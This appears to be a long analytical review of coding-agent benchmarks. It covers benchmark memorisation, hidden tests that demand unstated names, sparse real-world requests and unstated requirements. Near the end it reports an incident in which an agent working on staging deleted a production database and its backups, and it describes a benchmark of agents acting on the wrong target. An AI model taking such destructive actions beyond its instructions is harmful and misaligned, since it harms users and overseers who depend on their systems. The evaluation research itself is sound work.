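When users give the same description but want different things, training can't raise the limit on how often a model can guess correctly. But a benchmark has one fixed answer for each description, so a model that saw the answer in training can exceed that limit, even if nothing in the description or the repository points to the answer.

Suppose 16 tasks out of 100 require a name that nobody could guess, and two models each solve 67 of the other 84. If one has also memorized the name for half of the 16, it scores 75% and the other scores 67%. Yet both are equally good at working out what a description implies, and would do equally well on a private project that neither was trained on.

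GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. That is 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization could therefore affect scores enough to matter, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 solutions came from memory, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

To look for memorised tasks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference solutions and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions. After a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 recalled that the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint didn't include. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the check before the code that looks for the username under another label such as "email", which would have broken some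 logins.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such memories are. They showed models each issue in SWE-bench Verified piece by piece, without the repository, and had people judge whether the answers contained details the models had not been given. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorised solutions, because a model that knows Django well might name the right file without having seen the issue.

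They also disguised the repositories by rewording the issue, renaming the project's own files, functions and classes, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the fault, all without changing what the program does. In one example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`. The table gives pass@1 on the 500 tasks.

| Model | Original | Only names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
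| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on 300 tasks chosen for strong signs of memorisation. Rewording only the issue made little difference to the scores of any of the three models in the table.

Names also help a reader who has never seen the project, so some of the loss may come from the new names being less informative rather than from removing cues to memorized code. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 with the original code and 19 with the disguised code. This supports their view that the disguise mainly removes familiar cues, but the test is small. A loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The experiment also doesn't show how often models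 recalled a name that the hidden tests required.

Some newer models still reproduce published code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs from a specification and measures what share of the runs of 12 consecutive words or symbols in their code also occur in the original project. The share was over half on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on none for eight other models.

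### Where a fair implicit requirement ends

Some unstated requirements are fair. Anyone who reports a slow search page expects the fix to leave the search results intact, even if they don't say so. Requiring the unstated name `get_annotation` is clearly unfair, but many requirements fall somewhere between these two cases.

Yao and colleagues needed a rule for these cases because their tool, TestJack, checks for faults in code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. An AI agent compares the code with the description, writes new tests for anything that seems missing, and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second agent rejects tests for behaviour that the description doesn't require. TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, or 34.4%. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE.

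If a new test checks something the description only implies, TestJack falls back on its majority rule, which treats a requirement as inferable unless more than half of the models skip it. A model counts as skipping a requirement if most of its passing attempts fail the new test.

The rule is easy to apply without experts, but it defines "inferable" by what models do. A new release of one model can therefore change a description's classification from faulty to clear, even if nobody has edited the description. Memorization by the models also distorts the result. In the Django task, the rule would classify `edit_only` as inferable if most of the models had memorized the release notes.

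Yao and colleagues concede that models may skip a clear requirement, for instance because the software running an agent often instructs it to change as little as possible. Some of the 29 DeepSWE descriptions they classify as underspecified may therefore be clear.

TestJack also can't catch unfair failures, because it examines only attempts that passed. It assumes that the benchmark's own tests require nothing beyond the description. A correct solution to the pyreverse issue that used a different helper name would fail those tests, so TestJack would not examine it.

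OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro, uses a different standard. Its reviewing agents could search the repository to separate true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and the project's conventions resolve. This standard depends on the evidence a model had, not on what most models did with it, so a new model release wouldn't change the verdict. Applying it still requires judgement. The agents, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while human engineers found 249. Reviewers could disagree about the Django parameter, for example, because they would have to decide whether the ticket's wording outweighs the names already in the code.

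### Stating the names or accepting any name

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro* by giving the model the details that the tests check. They add a list of requirements to each issue and, where relevant, an interface that gives the names, parameters and file locations of new functions and classes. If a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. One task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, and its requirements specify a function called `stage_from_google_books` in a particular file.

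Without the requirements and interfaces, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions. But they removed the requirements and interfaces together, and the requirements also describe behaviour and indicate which files to change. Some of the fall may therefore have happened because the tasks became harder, and the experiment can't show how much was due to missing names alone.

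Stating so much also changes what the benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues write that their main results reflect how well models carry out a detailed request rather than how well they resolve ambiguity. Some requirements may be more detailed than necessary. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a review of 100 random tasks that draws on analysis by Claude, found that many descriptions included implementation details that no test checks. In one task, a test wrongly required an operator meaning "is not one of" to return false for the number 3 and a list without a 3, when the correct result is true.

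OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after its July audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests still required unstated details, some were too lenient, and some contradicted the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test expected two.

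Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587 of 731. In their review, the agents found about 170 tasks that were broken for reasons other than lenient tests, which leaves 561. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the 170, perhaps by guessing the expected detail or remembering it. In its February review, OpenAI had found some memorised SWE-bench Pro tasks, though far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

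A benchmark can also accept more than one answer. The tests in MBPP call a function by a fixed name and require a particular form of input and output, details the task description often leaves out. In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues fixed this with MBUPP, a version of MBPP that ignores the function's name and gives most tasks several sets of tests. A program passes if it satisfies every test in any one set.

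One task is to convert a binary number to decimal. The original tests pass in the number 100 and expect the number 4. MBUPP also accepts functions that take the text "100", or that return the text "4". Uniyal and colleagues found these alternatives by having models write programs and looking for those that fit the description but failed the tests. They also reworded the descriptions and removed instructions that no test checked, such as "using regex".

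The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in 25 attempts, with only the description as input.

| Model | MBPP | New descriptions only | New tests only | MBUPP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66% | 64% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% | 92% | 94% |
| Mistral | 50% | 46% | 66% | 62% |

The new tests account for nearly all of the gain, so many of the original failures were reasonable programs in a form the tests didn't accept. The models are old, and a user who receives one program would see lower success rates than these. The researchers also built the new tests partly from the output of models, so unusual but valid programs may still fail, much as under TestJack's rule. But they checked each alternative against the description, whereas TestJack counts how many models chose it.

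Tests can easily ignore names when a task needs only one function. In a repository, other code may depend on a name, and tests that ignore names would have to check the program's external behaviour, such as the diagrams that pyreverse draws. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests for this reason, with the aim of accepting any implementation of the requested behaviour.

Accepting several forms of input can also let through code that fails for the user. A natural Python answer to the binary task is `int(b, 2)`, which works on the text "100" but raises an error on the number 100. MBUPP counts this answer as correct, but it would crash in a program that stores its binary numbers as integers.

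## How short real requests lower success on repository tasks

A SWE-bench issue may leave out a name that the tests require, but it still contains much more detail than most people give a coding agent. GitHub's issue templates prompt users for details such as the expected behaviour, while someone typing to an agent might only write that a function crashes on empty input and needs fixing. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference, then cut benchmark descriptions down to what real requests contain and counted how many tasks agents could still solve.

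### What people leave out of a first request

Kim and colleagues sorted the content of each request into fields based on GitHub's templates, with five fields for bug fixes and three for feature requests. The table shows the share of requests that contain each field.

| Type | Field | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem, including any error messages | 99.8% | 100% |
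| Bug fix | Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Steps to reproduce the problem | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fix | Additional information, such as links | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature | Requested feature | 99.7% | 100% |
| Feature | Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature | Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

The 1,229 benchmark tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The 718 real requests come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected coding-agent sessions from developers who let a tool called Entire record them. Kim and colleagues took the first message of each session and kept 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then dropped more than half of these, mostly because a language model or another tool had written the text, including 523 that were plans written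 by the coding agent Claude Code.

Of the real requests, 88% gave only the problem or requested feature, alone or with additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. Their lengths differ less. Real requests average 1,427 characters, while the averages for four benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776. A user can make a request long by pasting in an error log without saying what the program should do instead.

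Users often have more to say after their first message. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent carries it out. Users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of prompts. A language model assigned these labels, and its choice of user type matched human judgement in only 69 of 100 sessions. Still, many users seem to know what they want but mention it only after they see the wrong result.

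The sample also consists of early adopters working on public projects, so the percentages from Kim and colleagues may not hold for company code or less experienced users. They used an earlier release of the data. In the much larger September 2026 release, 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

### How the researchers shortened the tasks

To compare detailed and sparse requests for the same task, Kim and colleagues prepared the benchmark descriptions in four steps:

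1. GPT-5.4 assigned every line of a description to one of the fields without changing the text.
2. The researchers kept the tasks that had something in every field. There were 302 of these, plus 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment, which the researchers filled in themselves.
3. GPT-5.4 rewrote each field in the style most common among real users, which is casual and confident and gives commands. It had to leave code and error messages unchanged.
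4. Another model checked the results and rejected 22 tasks, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

The researchers could then include or leave out any field without changing the repository or the hidden tests. For the main comparison, they matched the real requests as closely as they could by giving only the problem or feature in 278 tasks and including the additional information as well in 103.

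An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025), also rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble what developers type, using patterns from real interactions with agents. According to Kim and colleagues, each rewrite changed several properties of the description at once, so a lower score could come from missing information, different wording or both. The main comparison in RealSWE has the same problem, but its separate tests of style and of each field can help separate the causes.

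### How much success fell

Seven models attempted each version three times, using the same simple agent software. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Sparse tasks solved | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
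| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Success fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 24 of the 381 tasks. The average loss was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. The agents did little extra searching to make up for the missing information. Six of the seven took more steps, but only about one more per task.

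The ranking changed too, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. Kim and colleagues argue that the original scores would have led users to favour Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. The evidence for a real change in rank is weak. In the table, MiMo goes from 1.0 point behind Qwen to 0.5 ahead, a shift of 1.5 points. The paper's significant result, a shift of 3.7 points, counts a task as solved only if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. It is also just one of 21 possible comparisons between models, and with that many, one result this strong could easily arise by chance.

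### Which missing fields mattered

For four of the models, Kim and colleagues removed the fields of the bug reports one at a time. The table shows the four models' average success.

| Bug report | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 56.2% |
| Rewritten, all five fields | 56.2% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without environment | 55.1% |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4% |
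| Also without desired behaviour (problem only) | 46.4% |

Removing the first three fields lowered success by 1.8 points in total, and removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0. That last drop was between 7 and 9 points for each of the four models, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

The order of removal could have made the other fields look less useful than they are, because the researchers removed them while the desired behaviour was still present. Further runs with the two DeepSeek models make this unlikely. The models solved about 58% and 56% of the bug-fix tasks with all five fields, 48% and 45% with the problem alone, and 51% and 49% with every field except the desired behaviour. Reproduction steps, environment and additional information together made up for only about a third of the loss caused by giving the problem alone.

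An agent can often do without reproduction steps because it can run the code itself, and the error messages are still in the problem field. But running the code shows only what the program does now, so the agent still needs the user or other evidence in the project to learn what the program should do instead.

Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but this result is less certain. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost about 2 or 3 each, which could be chance. Only one of the paper's two statistical checks on the average effect excludes zero, and only barely. A smaller effect makes sense because a feature request already describes the behaviour the user wants. For example, one of the sparse tasks is to add an option to a Django command, and the description includes the option's name, `skip-checks`.

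Casual wording had no significant effect in any of the eight comparisons. On average, it left success on bug fixes unchanged and lowered success on features by 1.8 points, so a small effect on features remains possible. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed about 46,000 tasks attempted by one model and also found that wording was a minor factor. The best predictors of success were how scattered the reference solution's edits were and how large the repository was, and wording mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. But their measures of wording cover things like pronouns and sentence structure, not whether a request states the desired behaviour.

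### What one line of desired behaviour settles

One of the bug fixes concerns Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation from text files. Sphinx stopped with an error because a glossary defined both "MySQL" and "mysql". The sparse version of the request reads "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the error message. The original report, *glossary duplicate term with a different case* (williamdes, 2020), also has the line "MySQL != mysql term right ?" under "Expected behavior", where `!=` means "is not equal to".

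Without that line, at least three fixes seem reasonable.

| Possible fix | Error disappears | "MySQL" and "mysql" are separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the warning | Yes | No |
| Merge the two entries | Yes | No |
| Store each term with its original capitals | Yes | Yes |

All three remove the error, but only the last does what the user expected. Sphinx had been converting every term to lowercase before storing it, so the two entries looked identical. The developer stopped the conversion and chose to test only whether the stored term kept its capitals. An agent that hid the warning would leave the term in lowercase and fail that test.

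An agent might also have worked out the right fix from the "Additional context" field, where the reporter wrote that the problem had started a few hours earlier, perhaps with a new release. That suggests the older behaviour was correct, but the sparse version also omits this clue.

Even the full report didn't specify how links to glossary terms should behave. After the fix, links stopped working if their capitals didn't match the entry, and another user complained that this broke existing projects. The developer then made Sphinx look for an exact match first and ignore capitals only if it found none.

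### Details from users and details from tests

Some of the 8.0 points may come from details that no real user would have written. The requirements that Deng and colleagues added to SWE-bench Pro include such details, for example the exact web address that a program must use to request book data. Kim and colleagues merged these requirements into the descriptions before sorting the combined text into fields. In a bug report, a line about what the code must do probably counts as desired behaviour. Removing the desired-behaviour field would then remove both what the user wanted and what the tests happen to check.

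In feature requests, the same lines would mostly count as part of the requested feature, which every version keeps. SWE-bench Verified contains only 68 feature requests, so at least 121 of the 189 feature tasks must come from SWE-bench Pro. The sparse feature requests may therefore still be more detailed than real ones, which could partly explain why success on features fell so little. The paper doesn't give separate results for the two benchmarks, which would help settle this because SWE-bench Verified has no added requirements.

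RealSWE also uses the tests from both benchmarks, including those that reject valid solutions. These tests are the same in every version, so they can't explain a fall in success by themselves. But a sparse request allows more possible fixes, and a narrow test will reject more of them. Some of the additional failures may therefore be fixes that the user would have accepted.

Cutting down a long report can remove details that someone writing a short one would include. If a report has a separate section on expected behaviour, its writer doesn't need to mention that behaviour under the problem. Someone who writes a single sentence may choose it more carefully, for example by asking for two terms to be treated as different. The measured drop in success could therefore be too large. It could also be too small, because a model that has memorized a fix from its training data needs less of the description.

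The rewriting itself probably did little harm to the bug reports, since success was the same before and after it when all the fields were present. The 99% agreement between human reviewers and the model that checked the rewrites is weaker evidence. The reviewers found almost nothing wrong in their sample of 100, so their agreement with the model doesn't show whether it would have caught a bad rewrite.

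### Stronger models and longer conversations

Kim and colleagues tested none of the strongest available models, and they name GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing. Among the seven models they did test, better models weren't less affected. All seven lost between 10% and 16% of their original score, and the best lost 15%. Kim and colleagues didn't sort the failures by whether the repository contained the missing detail, so their results can't show how much of the loss better models could avoid.

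Companies that make coding tools already test stronger models on short requests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, on the grounds that the best models need less guidance. Version 4.1 of Cursor's benchmark uses ambiguous tasks from its customers' sessions, and the best score is 65.4%, by Gemini 4 Neon. Neither example shows how much the missing details lower success, which would require a score for the same tasks with full descriptions.

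Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, ran 75 tasks from three benchmarks, each first with the full description and then as a conversation. A model playing the user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed the remaining requirements one at a time. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% in conversation, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

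These losses are much larger than those in RealSWE, even though the agents usually received all the details eventually. When Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of 287 failures, technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%, and details the simulated user never mentioned made up 12%. Much of the loss therefore came from agents losing track of requirements over a long session.

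RealSWE gives the agent a single message and no chance to ask questions, so it can't measure how much clarification would help. In practice, agents seldom ask, and Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Some newer models ask more often. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), Claude Opus 5 asked frequently and passed more tests as a result, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes started coding immediately even when told to ask.

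## Requirements that developers leave out of issue reports

Even a detailed issue report omits some requirements, because its author usually describes the problem and not the code that will fix it. If an agent fails the hidden tests, the result doesn't show whether it missed a requirement, planned the change badly or made a mistake in the code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to tell these failures apart. It has 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, for a total of 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. SWE-RPG keeps the original reports, which average about 300 words, whereas RealSWE shortened its descriptions.

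### Six categories of unstated requirement

Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers from very large technology companies to learn what developers usually have to clarify. They asked what the engineers need to know before coding, which missing information they have to recover, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. From the interviews, the researchers derived six categories and 57 sample questions with answers.

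The first question in the table comes from the benchmark, and the others are invented examples. The last column gives the average number of unstated points per task.

| Category | Example of a question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | Should a fix for tab-separated files also change comma-separated ones? | 1.21 |
| Business semantics | Does an "active" customer include one on a free trial? | 0.60 |
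| Technical context | Which versions of Java must the code still support? | 0.72 |
| Interfaces and protocols | If a search finds nothing, should the function return an empty list or raise an error? | 0.99 |
| Code structure and naming | Which module should hold the new class? | 0.47 |
| Data-structure meaning | Does an empty field mean zero or unknown? | 0.54 |

The total is 4.53 points per task, or about 740 across the benchmark.

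### Building the reference answers

Each point is a question with a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues produced them in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 read the issue, the repository, the tests and the project's own reference solution. Using the engineers' questions as examples, it wrote questions and answers about important details that the issue left unclear.
2. Another agent checked each answer against the repository, the reference solution and a step-by-step plan for the change. It also looked for answers that gave away the implementation.
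3. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every answer.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the plans. To check a plan, the researchers had a coding agent follow each step, and they kept the step only if the resulting code was equivalent to the matching part of the reference solution. The agents under test received only the issue and the repository.

### Tabs and commas in OpenRefine

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data tables. It can import tab-separated or comma-separated files, and its `trimStrings` option controls whether it removes spaces at the start and end of each cell. According to the issue, tab-separated import removes these spaces even when the option is off.

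The issue doesn't mention comma-separated files, but according to one of the reference answers, the fix must change only tab-separated import. The reference solution adds two lines that stop the parsing library from trimming tab-separated cells.

An agent could work this out without asking. People who report a fault in one feature normally expect the others to keep working, and the agent can import a comma-separated file to see what happens to its spaces. The project's tests may also help. A copy of one test file on the website Rust Digger includes a test that turns trimming off and checks that a cell such as " 3.4 " keeps its spaces, whether the separator is a comma, a tab or detected automatically. Even if the copy dates from after the fix, the fix changed only the tab-separated path, so if this test passed, comma-separated import must have kept its spaces before the fix too.

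That makes the reference answer stricter than the behaviour requires. If an agent turned off the library's trimming for both kinds of file, comma-separated files would probably import exactly as before, but the agent would have violated the statement that the fix must affect only one path.

### How many tasks the agents solved

Zhou and colleagues tested three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3. The 18 combinations solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The model mattered more than the program. Model averages ranged from 22.3% to 46.6%, and program averages from 28.5% to 33.0%.

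Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged every failed run. It read the task, the reference answers, the plan and a shortened log of the agent's work, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the 18 combinations, as shares of all runs.

| Outcome | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 17.8% | 49.7% |
| Failed at requirements | 24.5% | 46.0% |
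| Failed at planning | 5.5% | 17.8% |
| Failed at coding | 7.4% | 37.4% |

The range from 24.5% to 46.0% therefore shows variation between combinations, and the percentages are of all runs, including solved ones. Missed requirements make up a larger share of failures. On average, 46.7% of all runs failed at requirements or planning. Planning must account for between 5.5 and 17.8 percentage points of that, so 29% to 41% of all runs failed at requirements, or 42% to 60% of the failures.

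These rates are less precise than they appear. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination twice on all 163 tasks, for 326 runs per combination. Yet the dozen different percentages they quote for individual combinations all correspond to whole numbers out of 163. If the percentages were based on all 326 runs, only about half of them should do so. The figures may reflect only one run per task, so a gap of a few points between two combinations could easily be chance.

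### How the agents differed

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex and Claude Code solved almost the same share of tasks but failed in different ways.

| Program with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Solved | Failed at requirements | Failed at coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40.5% | 26.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Code | 39.3% | 40.5% | 7.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that programs with similar success rates can have different weaknesses. That may be true, but the two programs also produce different logs, and a judge may find a misunderstanding more easily in a log where the agent explains what it is doing.

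The judge also checked how many reference points each agent's work covered. All three agents did best on functional intent and worse on interfaces, structure and data. Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2%, for code structure and naming. Codex scored 42.0% in that category and 41.9% on the meaning of data structures.

The scores for planning show why coverage is hard to interpret. The table gives averages over the six models.

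| Program | Tasks solved | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32.8% | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 28.5% | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 33.0% | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

OpenCode solved the most tasks although it covered the least of the plans. Its coverage scores may be low partly because it wrote less about its decisions, though the judge could also see its edits. Either way, a program can miss many more reference points than another and still solve as many tasks.

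### Whether missed requirements caused the failures

The mistake that makes a run fail can come after other, harmless ones. An agent might overlook a naming convention without doing any harm and later write a faulty loop that makes the run fail, and the rule would count this as a requirement failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of teams of AI agents, uses a stricter definition. An error is decisive only if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and the earliest such error counts as the cause. SWE-RPG's judge looks for the earliest departure without testing whether correcting it would have helped.

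If the judge had applied its rule strictly, it would have classified nearly all failures as requirement failures. An agent with an independent 70% chance of covering each of five points would cover all five in about 17% of runs (0.7⁵). The judge attributed roughly half of the failures to requirements, so it must have ignored many missed points, and the result depends on which ones it counted. Comparing failed runs with solved ones would be a useful check, because missed points would explain little if successful agents missed just as many. The published coverage rates don't separate the two.

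Zhou and colleagues compared the judge with people on 50 failed runs, and its label matched the human consensus in 46. On 50 decisions about whether an agent had covered a point, the two agreed 96% of the time. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement on failures could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. Even 81% is much better than the result for a judge that attributed every failure to requirements, which would be right about half the time. But if the reviewers followed the same rule as the judge, their agreement shows only that the judge applied it correctly.

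Labelling rules can strongly affect results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that naming the last step of a failed run matched the benchmark's label 67% to 96% of the time, because of how people had written the labels. They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found an action that had made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early. Many failures may therefore have no single decisive mistake for a judge to find.

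Several of the same researchers got a very different result with another benchmark, *LoLBench*. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 proposals for large changes to software such as the Python interpreter, and divided the blame for each failure among seven stages. On average, misunderstood requirements accounted for only about 6% of the blame, while failure to find all the code that needed changing accounted for about 33%.

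The tasks explain some of this difference, since the proposals average 5,000 words and probably leave less of the intent unstated. The method matters too. LoLBench can split a failure between stages, and it has a separate stage for finding the right code, which SWE-RPG counts as part of planning. The model that looked for misunderstood requirements also wasn't given the outcome of the run, while SWE-RPG's judge labelled only failed runs.

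The most direct test is to supply the missing information and run the agent again. Peng and colleagues did something similar by adding a list of files and a specification of the interfaces, both taken from the reference solution. Three agents then solved 16 to 22 more of the 100 tasks, and the best agent went from 14 solved tasks to 34. Missing information clearly caused some of the original failures, but the agents also learned where to edit from the file list, so how much of the gain came from requirements alone is unknown. Zhou and colleagues report no such experiment with their reference answers.

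### Requirements and free choices

The reference answers may also include choices that the developer could have made differently. If a developer puts a new class in one module when another would have worked equally well, someone who sees only the finished patch could easily conclude that the class had to go there. Hidden tests that require an unstated name create the same problem, but here it affects the explanation of a failure rather than the score.

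The researchers' checks only partly reduce this risk. Rejecting answers that give away the implementation should remove some arbitrary details, but one of the six categories covers structure and naming, where such details are hard to avoid. The other checks test whether an answer fits the repository, the plan and the reference solution. A developer's arbitrary choice also passes those checks, because the reference solution contains it. For plans, Zhou and colleagues told the judge to accept different files, names and designs that do the same job, but they describe no similar allowance for the requirements.

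The hidden tests could help identify which points matter, because missing a point can't by itself make a run fail if no test depends on it. Zhou and colleagues made sure the tests target the behaviour each issue asks for, but they don't report how many of the roughly 740 points the tests check.

### What an agent could learn from the repository

In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover missing requirements automatically. Their agent explores the repository and writes a structured description of the problem, the expected behaviour and the likely solution before another agent writes the code. They report an average improvement of 17.4% in issues solved over five other methods. REAgent also tests its patches and revises the description when they fail, so the extra information may not account for the whole gain.

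In one Django task, the issue doesn't mention that Python's name for the compression used in `.Z` files is "compress". An agent working from the issue alone assumed the name was "Z", and its fix failed. The same model wrote a working fix when given REAgent's description, which included the correct content type for these files. An agent can find Python's name for the compression by calling `mimetypes.guess_type` on any file name ending in `.Z`.

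Technical context of this kind is probably the easiest of the six categories to recover. An agent can run the code, and a project's build files usually list the versions it supports. An agent can often work out what a data structure means too, from the existing code that reads the data. If every function that reads an empty field treats it as unknown, a new function should probably do the same.

Nearby code can show where a new class belongs and what style its name should follow, but it rarely determines the exact name. Similarly, existing callers limit how a function's interface can change, but a new function may have several reasonable interfaces.

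Whether an agent can recover unstated functional intent depends on which detail is missing. It can often infer that a fix should leave other features alone, as in OpenRefine, but the repository may contain nothing about what someone wants from a new feature. Business semantics, such as what counts as an "active" customer, are probably the hardest to recover. If the documentation and tests don't define the term, the agent needs to ask someone who knows the business.

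Codex's two lowest published scores among the six categories were for structure and data, where the repository should help a good deal. Codex may not have examined the repository closely enough, or some reference answers may record choices that the repository doesn't determine. To find out, researchers could give several engineers the issue and the repository without the reference solution, and ask them the same questions. If the engineers agreed with a reference answer, an agent could have inferred it too. If their answers differed, either the agent would have needed to ask, or any reasonable choice would have been acceptable.

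## Agents that act on the wrong target

If an agent gives a new class the wrong name, a test fails and someone corrects the code. A wrong guess does more harm when the instruction doesn't identify which existing server, database or branch to act on, because the agent then changes something people are using. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS. Reportedly, an agent working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, deleted the production database and its backups. The instruction hadn't confined the agent to staging.

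The size of the possible loss changes how sure an agent should be before it guesses. Let p be the chance that its best guess is right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question that always brings the right answer. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c.

If asking a question takes two minutes and the agent's guess is right 70% of the time, asking saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than about seven minutes. If a mistake would waste an eight-hour day, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.6% sure. Running several attempts and comparing them, as ClarifyGPT does, doesn't help on a live system because the first attempt already changes the system.

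### How UnderSpecBench works

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to measure how often agents make such mistakes. Its 69 families of tasks cover routine infrastructure work, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documentation. The researchers wrote one fully explicit request per family and then swapped parts of it to vary three properties:

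- **Intent (four levels):** how clearly the request states the action.
- **Target (four levels):** how precisely it names the object, from a unique full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Possible damage (two levels):** whether the action affects a contained development system or a shared one where a mistake can't be undone.

This gives 32 wordings per family and 2,208 requests in total. All 32 wordings share the same system, tools and correct action, which the paper calls the safe action. The agents worked in isolated containers, and nobody approved their commands.

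After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. A run is a safe success only if the agent performed the safe action and nothing else. It has a wrong target if the agent acted on any other object, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. One run can have both faults. If the agent didn't act, a language model reads its last message and labels it as a question, a refusal, or a deferral, in which the agent offered only a plan or a trial run. A human reviewer agreed with 85 of 100 such labels.

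### One request in four wordings

This invented example resembles the family about deleting a temporary branch. A repository has two temporary branches, `tmp/alex-login` and `tmp/sam-login`, and the user wants to delete the first.

| Request | What is unclear |
|---|---|
| Delete `tmp/alex-login` from the test repository | Nothing |
| Sort out `tmp/alex-login` in the test repository | Whether to delete, merge or rename it |
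| Delete the old login branch from the test repository | Which of the two branches |
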